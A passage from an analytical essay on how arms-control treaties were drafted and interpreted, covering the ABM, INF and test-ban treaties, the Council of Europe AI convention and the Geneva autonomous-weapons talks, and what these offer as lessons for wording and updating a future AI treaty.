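Because the papers were secret, only a small group could judge whether Nunn or Sofaer was right. A senator writing in The New York Review of Books in February 1988 described the collection as disorganised, with contradictions and unexplained gaps. The Senate kept it in a special office, and only a few Senate staff had clearance to read it. Most of the documents were summaries American negotiators had written from memory, hours or days after a conversation, and no Soviet official had ever seen them. The senator thought that only papers both delegations had seen, such as exchanged drafts, were good evidence of what they had agreed.

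The dispute also delayed the next treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Nunn had already said that the Senate would not approve it without seeing the entire six-year negotiating record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Stall New Arms Pact*. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), it is doubtful that any senator ever read the record once it was provided. The Senate took until the end of May 1988 to approve the treaty, by 93 votes to 5, after a summit in Moscow forced a decision.

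The Senate consented to the INF Treaty on the condition, which Biden had proposed, that the United States interpret it according to the "common understanding" the president and the Senate shared at the time. That understanding is based first on the text and the Senate's resolution, and then on what the president's representatives told the Senate about the text's meaning. A president who wants a different interpretation needs either a statute or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol. The common understanding is not based on the secret negotiating record, so no later legal adviser could use that record to overturn the testimony.

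Senator Arlen Specter objected that this created a "doctrine of two treaties", one with the foreign government and one with the Senate (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*). Other Republicans noted that American declarations do not bind Moscow (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Reagan ratified the treaty, but in a message of June 10 he refused to accept that a condition could change the president's constitutional powers (Reagan Library, 1988).

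Specter identified a real problem, but the condition does more to reduce it than to create it. Testimony to the Senate is mostly public, so other governments can read it and protest before they ratify. The Senate has repeated the principle for later treaties and would probably do so for an AI treaty. If an American official testified that "catastrophic harm" excluded blackouts, that testimony could bind later presidents at home, and Belmar's diplomats would be wise to object at once.

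### Setting numbers for new technology

By 1987 Nitze thought the quarrel over broad and narrow readings had become a distraction. John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had also worked on the treaty, agreed and said the real issue was what counted as a component. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an approach that the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov had discussed with Nitze. The governments would list the new technologies and set a capability threshold for each, above which a device would count as a component. They had already done this for radars, setting a limit of three million for the product of average power in watts and antenna area in square metres.

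American and Russian negotiators took a similar approach in the 1990s to separate permitted defences against short-range missiles from restricted defences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the ABM Treaty would not limit a system whose interceptors flew slower than 3 kilometres per second, as long as nobody tested it against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, each government would still have to judge compliance for itself. These limits never took effect, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

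AI negotiators face the same question. Suppose their treaty limits training and an agreed statement provides for talks about "other methods" of making models more capable. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without another training run. Arden could then argue that its laboratories may develop and test such methods freely until the talks conclude. To prevent that argument, the drafters should define the restricted activity by its result, state that the listed methods are only the current ones, and use the same verbs in the agreed statement as in the main article.

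### A ban on "any" nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The missing definition matters at very small yields. Weapons scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium. In a subcritical experiment, this does not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a hydronuclear experiment, it starts a tiny one that may release less energy than a few kilograms of TNT.

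When the talks began, the nuclear powers wanted to keep some small tests. The United States wanted to allow yields of about two kilograms of TNT equivalent, while France reportedly wanted more than a hundred tonnes. In August 1995 France and then the United States announced they would accept a ban with no permitted yield, and Britain and Russia followed. Under this zero-yield understanding, the treaty forbids hydronuclear experiments but allows subcritical ones.

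Readers have to piece the understanding together from national sources, because neither the treaty nor any joint statement by the parties contains it. Those sources are President Clinton's 1995 announcement, speeches at the negotiating conference in Geneva, the article-by-article explanation that Clinton sent to the Senate in 1997, and what Russian ministers told their parliament in 2000. The American chief negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, assured the Senate in 1999 that Russia had categorically accepted a zero-yield ban. The Senate rejected the treaty that month, and it has not entered into force.

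Leaving out a definition was partly deliberate. In the 1997 explanation to senators, a definition was described as unnecessary and likely to cause problems. A technical definition might have given weapons designers a loophole, and "any" already rules out every threshold. This argument is reasonable, but it does not settle whether an energy release smaller than a firecracker's is an "explosion" at all. Negotiators could have settled that with a page of agreed examples instead of a formal definition.

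A better definition would have helped with the accusation since made against Russia, but not with the one against China. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it. A dispute about tiny yields depends on that standard, which the treaty doesn't spell out. In February 2026 a US under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. China denied this, and the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring stations said that its data did not confirm a nuclear test. A blast of hundreds of tonnes is an explosion on any definition, so that dispute is purely about evidence.

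The delegates were more open about postponing another disagreement. China wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used in engineering. In 1996 it dropped this demand in return for a clause that lets a review conference consider the subject. The conference can permit such explosions only by consensus, followed by an amendment. Until then they remain forbidden, so the current rule is clear even though China can still raise the issue.

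### Red lines without the lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Its signatories included twelve Nobel laureates and ten former heads of state and ministers. The text describes the dangers of AI but doesn't specify the red lines. A separate FAQ listed candidates, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that nobody can shut down.

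Segerie, one of the organisers, said the exact wording was too delicate for an open letter and had to be settled in a dedicated negotiation. Even the core team was unsure about particular phrasings, and Segerie thought some would do more harm than good. Including one specific line would probably have ended the project.

One critic replied that the Call was therefore hard to distinguish from a general request for AI regulation. The critic invented red lines against AI that threatens many jobs, communicates anything inaccurate or uses scarce water, and argued that all three fitted the organisers' definition. The critic also expected conflict once signatories discovered that they had endorsed very different things. Segerie answered that the Call had drawn some 300 media reports and that a technical body could turn agreed lines into tests and update them.

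The organisers' choice was defensible for an appeal, which is meant to attract support and creates no legal duties for those who sign it. The critic's warning applies more strongly to a treaty. If negotiators later cite the Call as evidence of broad agreement, they can fairly say that its signatories wanted binding limits, but not that they wanted any particular limit. Governments have not agreed on any such limits, with less than four weeks of 2026 left.

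### When old words acquire new meanings

Readers of an old treaty must decide whether a word keeps the meaning it had at signature. In 2009 the International Court of Justice answered this question for an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica a permanent right to navigate the San Juan River in Nicaragua *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would have excluded tourist boats, while Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". The court accepted Costa Rica's translation, partly because Nicaragua had used it in an arbitration in the 1880s.

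As a fallback, Nicaragua argued that in 1858 "commerce" meant trade in goods and not services such as tourism. The judges held that if a treaty is meant to last a very long time, and the parties use a generic term knowing that its meaning will probably change, a court should generally presume that they intended the meaning to evolve. "Commerce" was such a term, so Costa Rica could carry tourists for payment. But the right did not extend to police boats on law enforcement missions, because policing is not commerce in either the 1858 or the modern sense.

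Two of the judges agreed that the right covered carrying tourists, but for a different reason. In their view, the word kept its original meaning, and the right had widened through the two governments' practice, because Nicaragua had accepted the tourist trade over the years. This approach is more cautious because it requires evidence that the governments accepted the change. But it would work badly for a new AI technology, which might do its damage before governments had developed any practice around it.

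The majority's reasoning favours the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, which was of unlimited duration and used the generic term "ABM system". Terms such as "AI system", "control" and "cyberattack" would probably evolve in the same way in a permanent AI treaty. A court could apply "AI system" to a kind of machine that did not exist at signing. The presumption that terms evolve is weaker if the treaty lasts only five years, and it does not apply to numbers, so a court could not read 10^24 as 10^22. Drafters who want a term's meaning to evolve or stay fixed should say so in the definitions.

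### How a fixed computing limit loosens

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about every eight months, better training methods halve the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Later estimates differ, and some researchers think much of the gain appears only in very large training runs. The eight-month estimate is still good enough to show the size of the problem.

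If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a training run at the limit can produce a model that would have taken 2^(*t*/*h*) times as much compute on the day of signature. With an eight-month halving time, the multiplier after five years is 2^(60/8), or about 181. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then allow a model that would have taken about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP with the original methods.

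| Time since signature | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 years | 3.3 times | 8 times | 28 times |
| 5 years | 20 times | 181 times | about 4,100 times |

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a forbidden level. At the central rate, methods improve a hundredfold in about 53 months. After that, a laboratory could match a model trained at MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit with about 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no approval. On the 16 chips in MIRI's example, training would take about a week instead of two years.

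A treaty would slow improvements in training efficiency if it also restricted research on training methods, as MIRI's draft does, or if researchers had less computing power for experiments. The improvements wouldn't stop, because published ideas and better data would remain available. Delegates could try to keep the limit equally strict by halving it every eight months. After five years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and inspectors would have to monitor clusters that a small company can afford. A computing limit can therefore work without other rules for several years at most.

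### Ways of updating a treaty

Because ordinary amendments take years to ratify, many treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, put details likely to change into an annex that is easier to amend. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the convention's parties added that family of chemicals to the strictest schedule. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty began, and it took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That is quick for a treaty, but at the central rate an AI computing limit would loosen about tenfold in that time.

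The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a stronger procedure. A two-thirds majority of the parties voting can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, provided it includes most of the developed countries and most of the developing countries voting. The new limits bind all parties, including those that voted against them. Adding a chemical still requires an amendment. AI negotiators could copy this division by letting a majority change the numerical threshold for training runs but requiring an amendment to regulate a new activity.

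A technical body could act faster than a meeting of governments, especially if the treaty required it to lower the limit whenever measured efficiency rose by a set amount. But Daley expects political actors to use technical uncertainty to win arguments about when a computing threshold has become obsolete. Daley also notes that scientists spent two decades developing monitoring methods for the nuclear test ban, and that joint testing of AI monitoring needs much shorter cycles. Governments could agree on how to measure efficiency when they sign the treaty and leave only the application of that method to the experts.

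Review conferences are infrequent, so they are better suited to agreeing on what a term means than to revising a number. The ABM Treaty provided for one every five years, but the 1977 and 1982 reviews did not clear up its wording on lasers. An expiry date is harder to ignore, because the treaty lapses if governments do nothing.

Finke examines the opposite problem, how governments would decide that a limit on training had served its purpose and could safely be raised. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys set a test for this. They mostly cover states that want to leave early. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries and rates each possible condition for raising the limit on how accurately it reflects the danger, how easily the parties could verify it, and how well it respects their sovereignty and follows precedent. Finke gives accuracy the most weight.

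| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must agree | Medium | High | The limit may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to race when it arrives |
| One state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | Others may dispute it, as they dispute North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
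| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Somebody could stage one, and calm under a limit does not prove safety without it |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Few governments would want to create such a powerful body |
| Safety research and public preparedness have improved enough | High | Medium | Experts have no agreed test of "enough" |

The high rating for verifying an absence of incidents seems generous, because the United States and China have not agreed on what counts as an incident. Finke also acknowledges that it may be unclear whether to attribute harm to a system, its user or its maker.

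Finke considers several tests for the last condition in the table. An expert council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, but governments might weigh unemployment and extinction differently from the council and resent its power. The council could instead certify narrower results, such as a mathematical proof that a system obeys its safety rules, or the failure of paid testers to trick a capable model into giving harmful answers. Finke thinks no such test is sufficient by itself.

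Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice while keeping the limit in force. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with six in the ABM Treaty. Finke chose four months because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need to respond if an outside state started building one. If no outside state could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

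This plan is more careful than most proposals, but a government that wants the limit to end can reject every condition and refuse the extension. Finke partly anticipates this by suggesting that a chosen group of parties could approve the conditions. Keeping the limit in force until that group decides otherwise would be safer, though some states might then refuse to join. A fixed number is also a problem over five years, because at the central rate the limit will have loosened 181-fold before the parties vote on relaxing it. The agreement needs a fast procedure for lowering the number and a slower one, with wider consent, for raising it.

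### Telling a useful open term from a postponed dispute

Delegates can test an open term by applying it to known events. Suppose they cannot agree on a definition of "loss of control", but every delegation accepts that the Hugging Face intrusion was a case of it and that an ordinary software crash was not. The term is then useful because the delegates share its core meaning, and a list of agreed examples would help later readers more than a hasty definition. An open term also lets the treaty cover a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

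If half the delegations think the intrusion was a loss of control and the other half think it was a routine security fault, their agreement on the wording hides a disagreement about something that has already happened. Each government will sign with its own reading in mind, and the next intrusion will start the argument again. Delegates should sometimes accept this, when the rest of the treaty is worth having and no better wording can win enough votes. They should at least settle who will decide the point, by what date, and what everyone must do until then. China's clause on peaceful explosions meets the last requirement, since the ban applies until the parties change it. Agreed Statement D named a commission and an amendment procedure, but did not state whether testing could continue while the two governments talked.

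## What AI negotiations have already put on record

Governments have already faced questions like these in two negotiations about AI. In Strasbourg, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, finished a convention on AI in 2024. In Geneva, governments have talked for more than ten years about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. In September 2026 they agreed on elements for a possible instrument. Neither negotiation was about pandemics or models that escape control, but lawyers arguing over a later AI treaty could cite both as evidence of what governments would accept in writing about companies, national security, bans and human control.

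### The Council of Europe convention

The 46 Council of Europe members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Their committee worked from 2022 to March 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and a year after opening for signature it had none.

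The committee released several drafts, which anyone can compare, and an explanatory report accompanies the final text. But early in 2023, the committee moved the drafting into a group that only governments could attend. The news outlet Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this. Most accounts of what the delegations argued therefore come from journalists and campaigners.

The January 2023 draft covered AI systems run by public or private bodies. Under Article 3 of the final text, each party must apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's rules or by "other appropriate measures". According to Euractiv, the United States and several allies wanted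 to exclude companies unless a state chose to include them, and the European Commission resisted.

The explanatory report loosens this compromise further. It calls the duty binding but says parties need not pass new laws and may use administrative or even voluntary measures. Suppose Arden declared "other appropriate measures" and then published a code of conduct that its AI companies ignored. Belmar would argue that a code nobody follows does not address any risk, and Arden would reply that the report allows voluntary measures. Belmar has the better argument, because the report cannot override the requirement in Article 3 that the measures fit the treaty's purpose. But Arden could probably defend a weak code that its companies mostly followed.

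The only security exclusion in the January 2023 draft was for national defence, which the Council of Europe's statute puts outside its work. The final text keeps that exclusion and adds that a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Press reports described broad support for the national security exemption among governments, including in the European Union, whose AI Act has a similar one.

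Lawyers could disagree about the words "with the understanding that". A critic of an intelligence agency would read them as a condition, so that an agency that used AI to violate human rights would lose the exemption. The agency's government would read them as a reminder of duties it already has under other treaties. The explanatory report is more helpful on policing, which the convention covers unless national security is at stake. Governments will probably still claim the right to decide when national security is at stake.

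The final text also has no list of prohibited uses. In December 2021 an earlier committee had suggested that the treaty provide for bans or moratoriums, and named candidates such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, in which authorities rate people to decide their access to services. Article 16 instead requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, each party makes that judgment itself, should consider a ban only where the risk is unacceptable, and should have a procedure for lifting the ban later.

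A government accused of social scoring could argue that the negotiators knew of the practice and chose not to forbid it. Its accuser would answer that they dropped only a list of examples, and that the convention's articles on dignity and equality still apply. The accuser would have an easier case against a government that had never made any assessment, because the absence of that document would be most of the proof, as with Myanmar's missing genocide legislation.

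### Defining an autonomous weapon

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 they left the subject to a group of governmental experts under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

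The December 18 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system meets the definition even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, or if its users only want to destroy objects. The group reserved the right to modify the definition later and to exclude some types of system.

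By September 4, 2026, the last scheduled day of the talks, the definition depended on what a system "is capable of" doing and included a sentence about a "specific group of targets". Before the delegates adopted it, in den Bosch read out the understandings on which they had worked. An automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, preserves the statement. Under those understandings, "is capable of" applies to the whole definition, so neither the designer's purpose nor the weapon's primary function matters. The group "considered and did not adopt" proposals to make them matter. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.

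If an officer identifies one column of tanks and sends a drone to destroy it, the new sentence apparently excludes that case from the definition. If the officer instead sends the drone to look for any tanks in a valley, the definition covers the case because the drone selects from a class of targets.

The delegates thus rejected the purpose-based approach of the chemical and biological weapons treaties. A government whose air-defence gun has a rarely used autonomous mode would find it hard to argue that the gun is exempt because its main function is different. In den Bosch invited comments on the statement, and nobody disputed it. A week later, Ireland and Colombia both cited it as a basis for further work, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting.

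The gun's owner would answer that a chair's statement is not an agreed understanding, and that delegates hurrying to finish that evening did not accept it by staying silent. This is a fair point about the statement's formal status, but it is still far better evidence than an unexplained deletion, because the chair said in a formal session which proposals had failed, and every delegation had the chance to object.

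### Reversing "human judgement and control"

Under the December text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of these weapons within international law. The United States had consistently opposed fixed formulas like this one, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. The British campaign group Article 36 saw the phrase as shorthand for the more specific duties listed after it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

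The draft of July 2026 required "human judgement and control", without "context-appropriate", and explained that this did not mean constant direct control. In the final week in den Bosch proposed reversing the nouns to "control and human judgment", and adding that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. The delegations' reasons are in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript:

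- Israel supported the change because the old phrase invited people to read it as requiring continuous supervision. It wanted system design and mission planning to count as human judgment too.
- Britain also supported it, and argued that human mechanisms were only one part of the control that the law might require.
- Pakistan objected that if only the judgment is "human", somebody could argue that a machine may supply the control.
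- China wanted human control at the core of the provision and backed a return to the original order.
- Norway called the reversal a major concession. It could accept it only if the surrounding paragraphs made clear that people must be able to act on their judgments.

Singapore opposed an Irish proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". An air-defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene. Norway replied that the Irish wording required only that somebody be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law calls for one, and did not require constant control.

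The delegates adopted the reversed phrase. A government that wanted to launch a weapon and leave it unsupervised could later argue, citing Israel's explanation, that the delegates had abandoned continuous human control. Its opponents would reply that the July draft already ruled out a duty of constant control, so the reversal was not needed to remove one. They could add that Greece accepted the new word order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

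Neither argument addresses the harder question of whether a decision made before launch can be enough. Israel did not want to require a human determination for each use. Norway answered that the law of war sometimes requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change. Changing the order of "control" and "judgment" does not settle this disagreement. Ukraine said that leaving both terms undefined could be a deliberate strategy, but that delegates should adopt it "with our eyes open".

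The delegates reached a similar compromise on which law applies to the weapons. Israel wanted to mention only international humanitarian law, which is the law of war, while Pakistan and others wanted international law in general. The United States suggested the rules of international law "applicable in armed conflict", which Israel was willing to consider. Norway thought this meant much the same as the broader wording, since it would include human rights law wherever that applies in a war.

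Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final text narrowed the scope to humanitarian law alone. But when in den Bosch presented the report, he described the requirement of human control as serving compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Brazil used the same words. On that point, at least, Human Rights Watch conceded too much. Anyone who wants to argue that human rights law counts can still use Norway's reading.

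### What the delegates removed

At the start of the final week, the draft was much more detailed. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the provisions the ICRC most wanted to keep, including a ban on using these weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. The ICRC already regretted that the draft had no ban on weapons that target people. On September 1, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

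They cut it instead, and Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reported that Nicole van Rooijen, the head of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, also named those two, and noted that the adopted document had not yet been published.

The transcripts only partly support this account. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for September 3, Russia called the chair's revised draft a step in the right direction that needed more work, and the United States described its remaining concerns as a technical matter of stating the law accurately. Austria later complained of last-minute changes by "a few delegations" but did not name them. Israel and China had also asked in open session for cuts. The campaigners may well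 be right about who insisted in the informal evening meeting, but a later reader will have trouble proving it because the chair took the paragraphs on human control there.

| What the final text lost | Explanation on the public record |
|---|---|
| A duty not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | The chair said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties |
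| A ban on use when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Brazil and the ICRC regretted the loss, but the chair gave no reason when presenting the report |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | The chair had noted that some delegations did not see these as agreed legal terms |
| Legal review of weapons after modification | The United States said the group needed more time |
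| Human authorisation of important changes to a mission | Norway said the measure was not mature enough in time; Israel had argued that lawful updates may need no human in real time |
| Ethical considerations | Israel had called the passage a confusing mixture of concepts |
| References to design and development | Human Rights Watch reported the removal without giving a reason |

The deletion of the duty not to make unlawful weapons has the clearest explanation. The chair removed the paragraph partly to avoid weakening existing duties, and said that it might return in future negotiations. His statement is a strong answer to a manufacturing state that might argue the deletion left states free to build weapons that cannot comply with the law of war.

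The ban on uncontrollable effects is harder to defend from the record, because a government could claim that the parties considered the rule and declined to accept it. Panama prepared an answer at the September preparatory meeting, saying that nobody may interpret the report as inconsistent with existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. That answer is sound for the existing prohibitions, because removing a restatement of a rule does not repeal the rule. But the final text would not help a lawyer prove that autonomous weapons need a stricter rule of their own.

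The American explanation may limit what the United States can later argue about modified weapons. The US delegate listed the review of modifications among the subjects on which the group "simply needs more time". If the United States later claimed in a dispute that the delegates had rejected such reviews, its opponents could quote that statement.

Sources conflict on what the December version of the rolling text contained, which makes it harder to establish what the delegates deleted. Brazil said that every earlier version of the rolling text referred to reliability and predictability, but the copy of the December version on the website of Italy's disarmament delegation contains neither word. In the same copy, states should restrict the weapons' targets to "military objects", whereas the ICRC cites the December text as limiting them to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships.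 The wording the ICRC cites is much stricter, because it would rule out attacking a civilian bus that soldiers were using for the day. Either somebody has misdescribed the December text or two versions are circulating under one date. Any argument based on these deletions should therefore be checked against the official copy.

### Türkiye's statement and its weight

Türkiye wanted to explain its position when the delegates adopted the report, but was told that this would not be possible. It therefore spoke earlier on September 4, at the session where in den Bosch explained the definition. Its delegate put several understandings on record, according to the United Nations transcript:

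- The elements create no new legal obligations and do not prejudge the nature of any future instrument.
- Where the text has "must", it reflects duties that states already have. Each state's duties depend on the treaties it has joined, and Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.
- By accepting these passages, Türkiye does not acknowledge that they are customary law.
- The references to control and human judgment set no new standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct human control.
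- The group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

Türkiye asked for its statement to appear in the record and on the convention's website, and the chair agreed. If someone later cites the report as proof that human control is a customary rule binding every state, Türkiye can point to the statement as its objection. Other states can reply that the statement shows how one government read the text and cannot change what the rest accepted.

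Other states share Türkiye's view of the report's legal status. France and Portugal, which both supported the text, also said in the final week that the group was not negotiating a treaty. The claim that human control is not a new standard helps Türkiye less than it seems to, because the ICRC makes the same claim for the opposite purpose. The ICRC holds that existing law already requires people to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons. Türkiye and the ICRC could therefore agree that the report added nothing and still disagree about what a commander must do.

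Türkiye's statement is also harder to use because it came while delegates were still working on the text. It listed paragraphs by number and commented on them "as they stand", so a lawyer using it will have to check those numbers against the adopted report. After Türkiye spoke, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing its official date. He later gave the date of adoption as Friday, September 4, although Human Rights Watch said the meeting ended in the early hours of September 5.

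### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the convention's parties endorse their work and decide by consensus what to do next. The parties met in Geneva from November 16 until early on November 21. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

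Supporters gave several reasons. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. New Zealand wanted common obligations and a durable framework. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that governments should act before armies come to depend on the weapons.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. In September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. Singapore,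 which shares the goal of binding rules, warned that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

More expert work could address the American concern about time and detail, and might bring in states that Singapore wants to include, but it would not satisfy a government that thinks existing law is sufficient.

Reports of the bargaining are less reliable than these statements as evidence of a government's position. The Guardian's account, as relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and credited the Americans with looking for a compromise. The relayed version places European states among the supporters of a new protocol, then lists France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. France itself said in September that the next mandate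 could be for negotiations, though it would work with others on something less.

The outcome, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), was a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

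Some delegations had objected to the verb "negotiate". Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relying on a Swiss broadcaster, reports the conference president as saying that the parties settled on "develop" instead. The Associated Press and Nakamitsu both gave the English verb as "elaborate". "Develop" may be a translation of the French *élaborer*.

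In 2028 a government that dislikes the result could argue that the parties refused to negotiate, so the experts had no authority to produce a treaty. The change of verb is evidence for this, but "elaborate" is an ordinary word for writing treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding one. The Geneva mandate also lets the experts recommend a binding protocol, which would make little sense if they had no authority to draft one. The objecting government would do better to rely on the consensus rule, which lets it refuse the protocol whatever the verb means.

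## Writing and keeping a record that later readers can use

In Geneva, the clearest explanation of what counts as an autonomous weapon was a statement the chair read aloud, and it survives in an automatic transcript with no official standing. Negotiators who want later readers to accept a particular meaning have to decide where to record it, and someone has to keep that record where those readers can find it.

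### Seven places to put a meaning

Suppose delegates agree that "critical infrastructure" includes payment networks. They could record this in any of seven places, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Place | Legal reason for its rank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The article itself | Readers must begin with its words, and every party has consented to them | Hard to agree on and slow to amend |
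| An annex | It has the same force as the articles if the treaty makes it an integral part | Parties can often change it by a simpler procedure |
| An agreed understanding | It is context under Article 31 if all the parties made it in connection with concluding the treaty | Its status is open to argument if the text does not mention it |
| An explanatory report | It may be context if the negotiators accepted it along with the treaty; otherwise it only supplements the text | It often includes a notice that it is not an authoritative interpretation |
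| A chair's statement | It is part of the drafting record, and counts for more if nobody contested it | Silence in a tired meeting is weak evidence of agreement |
| A national declaration | It is evidence of one government's view | The other parties may never have accepted it |
| Private notes | They may not belong to the drafting record at all, because other delegations never saw them | Each government has its own version |

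A document carries more weight in interpretation if it counts as part of the treaty's context rather than its drafting record. A national declaration becomes context if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. An agreement reached during the talks looks like part of the drafting record, but the International Law Commission was willing to treat it as context too, as Le Bouthillier (2011) explains in *Article 32 Supplementary means of interpretation*. Parties may also write their own rules of interpretation, which could give the drafting record more weight than Article 32 does or forbid its use. Roberto Ago, a member of the Commission, expected states to do this very rarely. A more modest option for negotiators of an AI agreement is to list in the treaty, by title, the documents that form part of its context.

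Private notes are sometimes more useful than their rank suggests. In a 1988 judgment in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the International Court of Justice mentioned the American delegation's report on the conference that drafted the treaty. Critics object that the other delegations could not have answered a document they had never seen. This objection does not apply when a government's notes contradict its current argument, and Le Bouthillier thinks the notes could be particularly relevant then.

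### The Kampala understandings

The strength of an agreed understanding depends on its legal status, which negotiators sometimes forget to settle. In June 2010 the parties to the Rome Statute met in Kampala, Uganda, and adopted a resolution adding a definition of the crime of aggression. The definition covers acts of aggression that by their "character, gravity and scale" are a manifest violation of the UN Charter. In an annex to the resolution, the delegates adopted seven understandings by consensus. The seventh states that character, gravity or scale alone cannot make a violation manifest.

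Suppose a government fires one missile into a neighbouring country and kills 300 people in a market. The attack is very grave but small in scale, so a defence lawyer would rely on the seventh understanding. The prosecutor would ask whether the judges have to follow it.

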